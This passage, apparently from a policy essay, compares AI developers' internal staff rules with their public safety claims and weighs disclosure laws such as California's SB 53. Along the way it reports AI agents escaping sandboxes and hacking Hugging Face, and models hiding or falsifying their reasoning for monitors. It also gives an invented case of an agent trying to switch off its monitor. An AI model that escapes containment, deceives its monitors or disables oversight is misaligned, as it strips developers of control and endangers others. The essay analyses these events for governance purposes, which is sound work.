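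Both arguments have some merit. A company has a reason to understate a rating that can trigger a pause. Removing that consequence makes it easier for the company to be honest, but outsiders can no longer check the rating against what the company does. Anthropic may have been more candid in its "low" rating in August than it would have been under the old policy, but the rating also commits it to much less.

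### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 24 February, along with version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff began using Mythos Preview the same day. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic considered significantly less capable than Mythos Preview. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, readers on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether the report should have covered it.

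Under version 3.0, a risk report must cover every publicly deployed model, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research falls into that category.

The answer therefore depends on what Anthropic had determined by 24 February. Its 24-hour review had found nothing serious enough to delay the launch further, so its leaders could honestly have believed that morning that Mythos Preview posed no significant extra risk. The reporting schedule may also have mattered. Mowshowitz says the company's risk reports only cover events up to a month before publication, and with that cut-off, a February report would have missed the model.

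So the policy probably didn't require Anthropic to include Mythos Preview. The public still had reason to expect more, because Anthropic's change log for the policy (2026) describes risk reports as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models". Readers of that description would not have guessed that employees were starting to work with a much stronger model on the day the report appeared, and the report could have told them in one sentence.

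Some readers suspected that Anthropic had chosen the date to keep the model out of the report. This seems unlikely, because launching the model a day later would have excluded it more clearly.

LessWrong users also questioned what happened over the next six weeks. After determining that an internal model belongs in a risk report, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes its analysis. It published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, Anthropic would have missed the deadline if it had made that determination between 24 February and 8 March. But version 3.0 didn't set a date by which Anthropic had to decide. Because the 30 days begin only once a company decides, it can delay the deadline by putting off the decision. Outsiders could therefore hardly ever prove a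 breach.

The author thinks Anthropic probably did break a separate rule, which requires a discussion when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Outside partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April. One commenter replied that "public" naturally means the general public, which still couldn't use the model. Another pointed out that Anthropic had cited the public-deployment rule in the system card to explain why it was publishing. The first commenter's reading is closer to ordinary English, but it would be awkward for Anthropic to rely on it after citing the rule.

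Anthropic is not known to have replied to either question. It did respond within three days to a different complaint about its April assessment, clarifying that its optimism applied only to failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has also rewritten the relevant parts of the policy. Under version 3.1, which took effect five days before the Mythos announcement, it compares an internal model's risks with those of models in earlier risk reports rather than public models. In May, version 3.3 changed the rules for updates on individual models. Anthropic's change log summaries of the two versions don't mention Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether the edits were a response to the criticism.

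### Models that stay inside

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the danger of cyberattacks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited it to selected defenders, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's own staff used the model heavily throughout, which fits a fear of misuse by outsiders.

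*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers responding to the model should consider the risk of losing control of AI, and not only the risk of misuse. If that is right, withholding the model from the public dealt with only part of the danger, because a misaligned model could do some of its worst damage inside the company that built it. The argument gets some support from Anthropic's April assessment, which left out use by the general public and concentrated on what the model might do with its access to powerful organisations' systems.

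The limits on access were also less secure than they looked. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web reported that they had used several models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, and that the route had stayed open for several weeks. If the main danger of Mythos Preview was that the wrong people would use it, this was a considerable lapse.

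Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. It did not cite danger as a reason for keeping the model internal. Mowshowitz thinks the model may be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help Anthropic's competitors.

The test results fit specialisation best. On a measure of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capabilities, its lead equalled only about a month of normal progress. So restricting a model to staff doesn't by itself show that it is too dangerous for the public.

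Google announced on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). No known account describes how widely Google's staff were using Argon or what rules they had to follow, so it is hard to tell whether Google was worried about what the public might do with the model or about how the model might behave.

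### OpenAI's framework and its case for gradual release

OpenAI argues that models should be released gradually because limited use reveals problems that tests miss. Its conduct in the spring was consistent with that argument, when a small group of employees found the long-running model's failures before anyone outside the company could use it.

The argument applies less well to a model that OpenAI never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the public can't adapt to a model it never sees. The agents were also taking a test when the attack began, so OpenAI wasn't gradually introducing the model to users at the time.

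OpenAI's written commitments on internal use are fairly limited. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, applies to released models. It applies to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Before OpenAI approves continued development and internal use of a covered model, it must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. The framework addresses severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

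Nothing the long-running model did came close to that. OpenAI's separate requirement for extra safeguards while developing a Critical model didn't apply to it either, because Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI was therefore stricter internally in the spring than its commitments on severe harm would have led the public to expect.

The restrictions on Astra in August were consistent with the framework, in which OpenAI says it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It treated Astra's cyber capabilities this way several weeks before confirming them.

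OpenAI's listed security measures also include running models in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and restricting outgoing connections by default. Its agents got out of such environments in July, and another model did in September. OpenAI had described how its systems were supposed to work, but they were looser in practice.

### The verdicts

| Company and date | Public claim | Conduct inside | Verdict |
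|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March to May 2023 | Bard users should leave out information that identifies people | Testers also had to leave out internal information | Stricter inside |
| Google, from June 2023 | Bard users should leave out confidential information | Staff had similar advice | Consistent |
| Google, September 2026 | Safety concerns justify withholding Gemini 4 Argon | Limits on staff unknown | Consistent, on very little evidence |
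| Amazon, early 2026 | Claude Code is fit for customers to use | Engineers needed approval for production code but could use Claude through Kiro | No bearing on safety |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk is very low | Contractors' chats ran without bioweapon filters | Looser inside |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Misalignment risk is very low, but higher than before | Staff used Mythos Preview heavily after a 24-hour review | Consistent |
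| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Only selected organisations can use Mythos Preview | Some contractors gained unauthorised access | Looser inside |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | More capable models need more rigour | Staff used Model 2 heavily as further failures came to light | Probably looser inside |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | Limited use reveals problems that tests miss | Limited staff use revealed such problems | Consistent |
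| OpenAI, spring 2026 | Commitments on internal use concern severe harm | OpenAI paused a model after minor incidents | Stricter inside |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | A possible Critical model needs extra safeguards | OpenAI paused work on Astra that lacked them | Consistent |
| OpenAI, July and September 2026 | Models run in sandboxes with restricted connections | Models reached the internet | Looser inside |

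In most of the "looser inside" cases, a safeguard failed or the company overlooked a gap. Only the heavy use of Model 2 was deliberate. These cases suggest overconfidence more than dishonesty. But a company that knowingly had laxer rules than it claimed would be unlikely to publish them, so outsiders would seldom hear of it.

The table also makes companies that disclose more look worse, because critics have very little to compare when a developer publishes neither ratings nor failures. Anthropic disclosed the missing bioweapon filters and the websites its agents had hacked, and Mowshowitz praises it for revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

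### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They told her that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

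The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and never release them. The article's headline, that the models are too powerful to "ever" release, is stronger than what some of the sources believed.

Anonymous testimony from this many people is good evidence that the debates are real. Sources who could lose their jobs may be franker when nobody can identify them, and two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same argument. Many of them probably own shares in their companies, and Anthropic had gone public only five days earlier. Some may have risked their own money by talking, though reports of a frightening model can also impress investors.

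Mills's interviews are much weaker evidence of how common the fears are. Suppose 5,000 people at the two companies know enough about the unreleased models to have an opinion. If only 2% of them were afraid to release the models, a reporter could still find 100 worried sources, about four times as many as Mills needed. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. A confidential survey of everyone who works with the models would measure how common the fears are better than another two dozen interviews would.

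Readers can't easily check the technical claims either, because they don't know which sources had tested the models and which had heard about the results from colleagues. But OpenAI's own accounts of the July attack and the September escape support the claim that some internal models are hard to contain.

Private and public beliefs differ less in the testimony than one might expect. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who had written on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The sources mainly feared that their executives would put profits before safety, and several thought the executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

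Anthropic staff can report violations of the company's safety framework through an internal process, and in February the company added a way to ask about possible violations informally. Neither channel helps an employee who thinks the company is following the framework but the framework is too weak.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered more directly, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a good reply to proposals to solve the problem by withholding models from the public. If the sources are right that nobody can reliably contain the models, heavy use by staff is also dangerous, and the companies would need to restrict their own engineers as well as their customers.

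### The charge of insincerity

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

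The organisers concede that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a "disconnect" between Anthropic's branding and its conduct.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three main charges against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI while advertising the technology to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

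The critics are right that Anthropic weakened its commitments, but less fair in saying it did so "quietly". The company published the new policy with its reasons, and *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

The statement is not entirely clear about what Anthropic did wrong. If the company uses safety as "branding", its leaders may not believe their own warnings. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the danger was a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The leaders of such a company would be sincere, even if they were wrong.

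Anthropic's treatment of its own staff is evidence against the first accusation. When it held Mythos Preview back for a day in February, the public didn't know the model existed, so the delay couldn't have impressed anyone until the company described it in April. Leaders who saw the danger only as a marketing theme would have had little reason to delay it. But a day's delay and better monitoring don't answer the accusation of recklessness, because people can sincerely fear an outcome and still take too large a risk of causing it.

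Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, unhappy about draft legislation that Anthropic had secretly circulated to US lawmakers, asked why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then gave another defence in October, describing the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which building AI responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for others.

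These defences partly conflict. If rivals reliably copied good practice, Anthropic would have less reason to fear being overtaken while it was careful. Anthropic could reply that rivals copy easy precautions but not burdensome ones. That is plausible, but the race to the top would then fail for the precautions that matter most.

OpenAI's framework offers some support for Amodei's view. The company acknowledges drawing on the idea of responsible scaling policies, which METR proposed and Anthropic adopted in 2023. But OpenAI also wrote the framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union, so legal pressure may be much of the reason it exists.

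Anthropic has also said it remains willing to stop. In April, it clarified that its policy lets it pause development whenever it thinks fit. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Critics can reasonably give the policy little weight because it allows a pause without committing Anthropic to one. The delay is better evidence because it presumably slowed the company in a close race, but its strength as evidence depends on how long it lasted and what Anthropic gave up.

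## Whether developers should have to disclose their internal rules

Outsiders can't judge the significance of Anthropic's delayed training run without knowing how long the delay lasted, and no law requires the company to tell them. Nor does any law require developers to disclose most of the rules they set for their own staff. California, New York and the European Union have begun to regulate the internal use of AI models, but they mainly ask developers to describe risks. A company could probably comply with all three sets of regulations without showing anyone its rules on what engineers may do.

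### What the law requires now

California has the most detailed law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

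The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them, and the public can't get them through a records request. Legislators may once have intended more openness, since Stanford Law School (2025) analysed a draft from that August and labelled the same subsection "Internal use assessment publication".

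Neither document has to list what staff may do with AI. A company might mention a rule like Anthropic's 24-hour delay when it explains how it manages risk, but it could also leave the rule out. The Act's closest requirement is that the reports developers publish when they release a model include any general restrictions on its use. Those restrictions apply to customers, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. All these duties concern the developer's own models, so they don't cover Google's limits on Claude Code.

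The Act sets its bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, which is about as high as the bar in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could therefore have left its spring pause out of a summary, unless it thought the model's misbehaviour pointed to a danger of that size.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has nearly identical provisions on internal use and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will send confidential quarterly summaries to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that large frontier developers must also register with New York every two years, so officials there will know which developers to ask. California has no such register. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*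 (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for such models began on 2 August 2025. Charnock and colleagues quote its Measure 7.1, which asks developers to report to the EU's AI Office how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development, oversight and evaluation of other models. The report could show that a developer lets a model write training code, but the developer doesn't have to include what it forbids.

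These reports become due when a company places a model on the market. An internal model may count as on the market once the company builds it into a working system for its own use, but nobody has tested this reading. If the reading is wrong, the AI Office will see little about such a model beyond the company's general framework.

| Law or code | Filing | Who sees it | Does it cover staff rules? | Does it cover rivals' tools? |
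|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework | Everyone | Only if the developer chooses to include them | No |
| SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Only if the developer chooses to include them | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework and quarterly summaries | Everyone sees the framework, and the Department of Financial Services sees the summaries | Only if the developer chooses to include them | No |
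| EU code | Model report | AI Office | It covers uses but doesn't ask for a list of prohibitions | No |

Federal law can pre-empt SB 53, but none seems to have done so by November 2026, when Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, was still discussing the choices California faced in implementing the Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

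Even on risk, which the state laws do cover, regulators may learn less than they need. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a company can decide when its engineers' use of a model counts as extensive. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, through further training and new connections to other software. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it needn't report anything before the next quarterly summary. That summary won't contain the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check it.

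### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The case doesn't seem to depend on SB 53's duties on internal use, even though the agents were running inside OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older, more general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The case could still involve SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law also prohibits unlawful business practices.

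Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the Act, considers that a mistake. The Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain the gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

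In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its request to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) is some evidence that the attack changed OpenAI's view of the risk, but a company facing an investigation also has good reason to look cooperative.

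Internal rules also matter to the lawsuit because California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how carefully it tested its models. To prove the first claim, the state will need to know what those policies were, and it has found this kind of information hard to get. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

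OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have considered some of the others too minor to publish, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour. The spokesperson also said the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major developer had found. Both sides have a point, since OpenAI has published far more about its failures than most of its rivals but chose what to publish.

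### Two proposals for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose more disclosure than any current law requires. They want developers to answer 15 questions about internal models, three of which concern rules for staff: prohibited uses, employee policies and access. They argue that a list of prohibited uses would let outsiders check whether the company had thought about dangers such as a model changing its own weights, and that information about access would help outsiders judge the risk from a disloyal employee.

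However, none of the three is among the four questions that Charnock and colleagues would put first. Those four ask:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond;
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards it applies to internal models;
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

Charnock and colleagues chose these questions because the answers would be valuable and easy to provide. The choice makes sense if the main aim is to learn how safe a company is, because the share of changes that experts review is better evidence of safety than a list of bans. It makes less sense if the aim is to learn what the company believes, because a ban shows that the company was willing to give up something useful. A list of prohibited uses wouldn't be much of a burden either, since a company that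 has such rules has presumably written them down. The first priority would capture some of the same information, because a company's planned responses to bad behaviour might include withdrawing a model from staff.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. They prefer regular reports to a section in each system card, because a card describes a model at its release and might not mention work unrelated to that model.

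Stix and colleagues (2025) want developers to write good rules as much as they want them to disclose those rules. They propose that each developer adopt an internal usage policy that specifies who may use an advanced model and for what, with a body to oversee its use. Selected outsiders, such as government agencies, would receive information about internal deployment. Requiring a policy would help with companies that have no formal rules, like the developer that told the Future of Life Institute it had no risk-management requirements for internal deployments. Such a company would have no rules to disclose, but having to write a policy would make it decide what to allow. However, a policy required by a regulator reveals less about what the company believes than one it adopts freely.

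### What disclosure could add

A developer can change an internal rule before the public knows that anything is wrong. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff in the spring but did not describe the episode until 20 July, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a regulator had learned of the pause when it began, an official could have asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its tests as closely as its engineers' everyday use of agents, and OpenAI would have had to say no. The official might not have thought to ask, and the agents behind most of the attack ran on a different model. But without notice of the pause, nobody outside the company had any reason to ask.

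Disclosure would also help judge whether a company's public claims are sincere. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Suppose a company publicly says that its test environments are secure, a month after its head of security stopped engineers from using them because agents kept getting out. Her order would be strong evidence that somebody senior knew the claim was false. Without it, a court might have to accept that the company was honestly mistaken.

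Requiring every developer to report the same things would also make comparisons between companies fairer, because a company could no longer protect its reputation by staying silent.

If observers could see more of a company's decisions about the same model, they could also estimate more precisely how risky the company thinks the model is. They would still have to guess how much the company valued each use.

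### Secrets, security and honest record-keeping

Companies would object that their rules contain trade secrets, and some rules do. Rivals could learn that a new kind of training exists from a rule that bans using agents to edit its scoring system. xAI has challenged a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to PPC Land, xAI argues that this information is highly confidential and that forcing a company to publish it violates the right to free speech. The secrecy argument is weaker for most staff rules than for training data, because competitors would gain little from learning, for example, that an engineer needs her manager's approval to run an agent overnight.

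A law requiring developers to disclose their staff rules could copy SB 53's sensible approach to exceptions. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

Security is a better reason for keeping some rules private. If a company requires a person to check any job that runs for more than eight hours, a thief who reads the rule will keep his jobs under eight hours. A misaligned model might do the same if the rule ends up in its training data. Filing the rules confidentially reduces this danger but puts records of several companies' weaknesses in one government office, which would attract hackers.

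Developers also complain about having to file similar documents with several governments. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would save work where the documents overlap. It wouldn't help with staff rules, because filing with one government can't satisfy another if neither asks for the information.

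A harder problem is that nobody may be able to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false report would remain on the record for regulators to use later. That deterrent is probably too weak. Someone would first have to discover that the report was false, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what six weeks of AI agents cost OpenAI for its heaviest internal users.

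An employee might do so, but the Act's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that her team ignores the limit on overnight jobs would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

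Disclosure could also make companies less honest with themselves. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that a company might examine its own practices less closely if it had to publish what it found. SB 53 gives lawyers a similar reason to keep promises vague, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and specific commitments are easier to break. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 and broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

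### When a rule has an audience

Another objection to mandatory disclosure applies especially to rules that observers want to use as evidence of belief. A company that must by law publish its staff memos will write them with customers, investors and regulators in mind. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to do well on it.

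Suppose the leaders of four out of ten AI developers fear that their agents might sabotage the company's work. While staff rules are private, three of these four companies forbid agents to run unattended overnight, and one of the other six does so to save money. Before learning whether a company has this rule, an observer would put the chance that its leaders fear sabotage at 40%. If she learns that it does, she can raise her estimate to 75%, because the leaders of three of the four companies with the rule fear sabotage.

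Then a new law makes companies publish their rules. Customers begin to expect a ban on overnight use, so all four worried companies adopt it, along with five of the other six. Only four of the nine companies with the rule are worried, so the observer can be only 44% confident that a company with the rule is worried. She can be sure that the leaders of the one company that still allows overnight use aren't worried, but she knows hardly more about the other nine than she did without any documents.

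If developers had to disclose their internal rules, they might hide real worries as well as invent false ones. A developer that sells agents to banks won't want to disclose in a staff rule that agents sometimes delete files. It could instead change a default setting or have managers warn staff in person. The engineers would be just as careful, but regulators would have no written rule to read. If Meta had expected to publish its memo about distillation, the company would probably have made it as bland as its public statement about responsible use.

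This objection seems decisive against publishing the full text of staff rules to learn what companies believe, but it is weaker against publishing them for other purposes. In the example, four more of the unworried companies now stop their agents at night, which should make accidents rarer if they obey the rule. A regulator who cares mainly about preventing harm might be happy with that, even though the rules have become worse evidence of what companies believe.

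Publicity also does less to weaken evidence from actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing a useful model from hundreds of engineers for a month. American fund managers' holdings in their own funds predicted returns even though disclosure was compulsory, perhaps because investing for show would have meant risking their own money. This suggests asking AI developers more about what they have given up than about their written policies.

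### Four narrower remedies

Regulators don't have to choose between publishing every rule and seeing none.

Developers could file their staff rules confidentially with a regulator. California could set this up with little extra work by requiring companies to attach the rules to the summaries they already submit. It should ask for the original documents, because a new description written for officials would leave out the details that make the originals useful. Customers and investors wouldn't see the filing, but a developer may care more about impressing the regulator than about impressing customers, because the regulator can sue it. The regulator would also receive many rules unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as bans on pasting client lists into chatbots.

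Independent evaluators could read the rules inside the company and compare them with what staff do. They should also see the exceptions. A rule may be years old or come from a lawyer's template, but an exception requires somebody to decide that a particular team needs it and that the benefit is worth the risk. Google's exemption for some DeepMind teams revealed more about its view of Claude Code than its general restriction did. METR has shown that developers will allow this kind of inspection, though on terms that let them withdraw or redact. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but not to give them access, so further legislation would have to guarantee access.

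Developers could report only when they restrict, pause or relax their staff's use of a model. These reports would focus on decisions with real consequences for the developer, which are harder to stage, and would give regulators far less to read. But a company might hesitate to pause if it then had to explain itself to the government, or it might call the pause "maintenance". Requiring the same report when a company relaxes a rule or gives its agents new powers would help, because the company couldn't avoid reporting simply by never pausing. A short form and a promise not to punish companies for what they report would also help.

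Developers could keep dated copies of their rules, exceptions and risk estimates for perhaps five years and hand them over after a serious incident. Managers write most freely when they don't expect outsiders to read it, so this remedy probably distorts the evidence least, but it provides no early warning. The dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas suggests that the law would have to specify which records a company must produce, or the regulator might receive redacted messages. SB 53's five-year rule isn't enough, because it covers only the full versions of documents that a company has published with redactions.

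| Remedy | Who reads the rule first? | Main advantage | Main weakness | Likely effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Anyone can compare companies | Companies write for the public | Large loss |
| Confidential filing | A regulator | Could use an existing channel | Hard to check, and a lot to read | Moderate loss |
| Access for evaluators | Inspectors inside the company | Tests whether staff follow the rules | Needs skilled people and guaranteed access | Moderate loss, partly offset by checking |
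| Reports of pauses and changes | A regulator | Early notice of costly decisions | Could discourage pauses | Small to moderate loss |
| Records for later inspection | Usually nobody outside | Preserves what people wrote at the time | Too late to prevent the incident | Smallest loss |

The best combination is probably confidential reports of pauses and changes, backed by a duty to keep the original records. The reports would provide early warning, and the records would discourage misleading reports because investigators might later compare a report with the memo staff had received. Evaluators could also check a sample each year, so that a false report might be caught even if there was no incident.

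The law would have to define a reportable change by what the model can do, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting a change by saying it was made to save money. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests a similar approach for deciding which internal systems to regulate. A developer might have to report any significant change in which staff can use a frontier model, how long it may run unattended, or whether it can reach model weights, training code or monitoring systems. This definition would rightly exclude most rules on rivals' tools, which seldom affect safety, though it would still cover a rival's coding agent with access to training code.

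### What a useful filing might contain

A short report to a regulator could reveal a lot. In an invented example, 3,000 engineers at a developer use an internal model for coding. On 3 March, the developer stops most of them from leaving the model to work alone for more than an hour, and reports this change to the regulator.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The limit on unattended work fell from 24 hours to one |
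| Which model is affected? | An internal model, more capable than any the company has released |
| What prompted the change? | On 1 March, an agent twice tried to switch off its monitor |
| Who decided? | The head of security, against the advice of the head of research |
| Who is exempt? | 30 engineers who are training the company's next model |
| What does the limit cost? | About $200,000 a day in lost work |
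| How large a loss does the company fear? | About $300 million |
| When will the limit end? | When a new monitor catches at least 95 of 100 staged attempts |
| What is attached? | The original message to staff |

The company lifts the limit after 15 days, at a total cost of $3 million. If it was acting only on its expected losses, it must have thought the limit would reduce the chance of a $300 million accident by at least one percentage point. The regulator can compare that figure with the company's public statements. If the company was telling customers in the same week that such accidents were practically impossible, the regulator could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

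The 30 exempt engineers work on the next model, where sabotage could do the most damage. The company may have accepted a higher risk because their work was so valuable, or it may have been less worried than the limit suggests. An evaluator could use the computer logs to check how much the limit reduced unattended work. If agents worked unattended for 9,000 hours a day before the limit and 6,000 afterwards, mostly for the exempt team, the limit removed only a third of the exposure.

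The company would also have to report why it ended the limit. Suppose it had required the new monitor to catch 95 of 100 attempts, but ended the limit when the monitor caught only 91, two days after a rival released a stronger model. That would suggest competition had influenced the decision. If the company had waited for the monitor to reach 95, its original concern would look more sincere.

If a company reported only that it "applies proportionate restrictions to advanced models and reviews them regularly", its report would be useless by comparison. Any developer could write that sentence, whatever its leaders believed about risk, so its likelihood ratio would be about 1.

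The public needn't see the full report. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents without identifying the companies, and it could do the same for changes to staff rules. The state might report, for example, that developers had imposed nine new limits in a year and that a model's behaviour had prompted six of them. With so few frontier developers, readers might guess which company had imposed some of these limits. But if the public saw only totals, a company would gain little from writing its reports to impress people.
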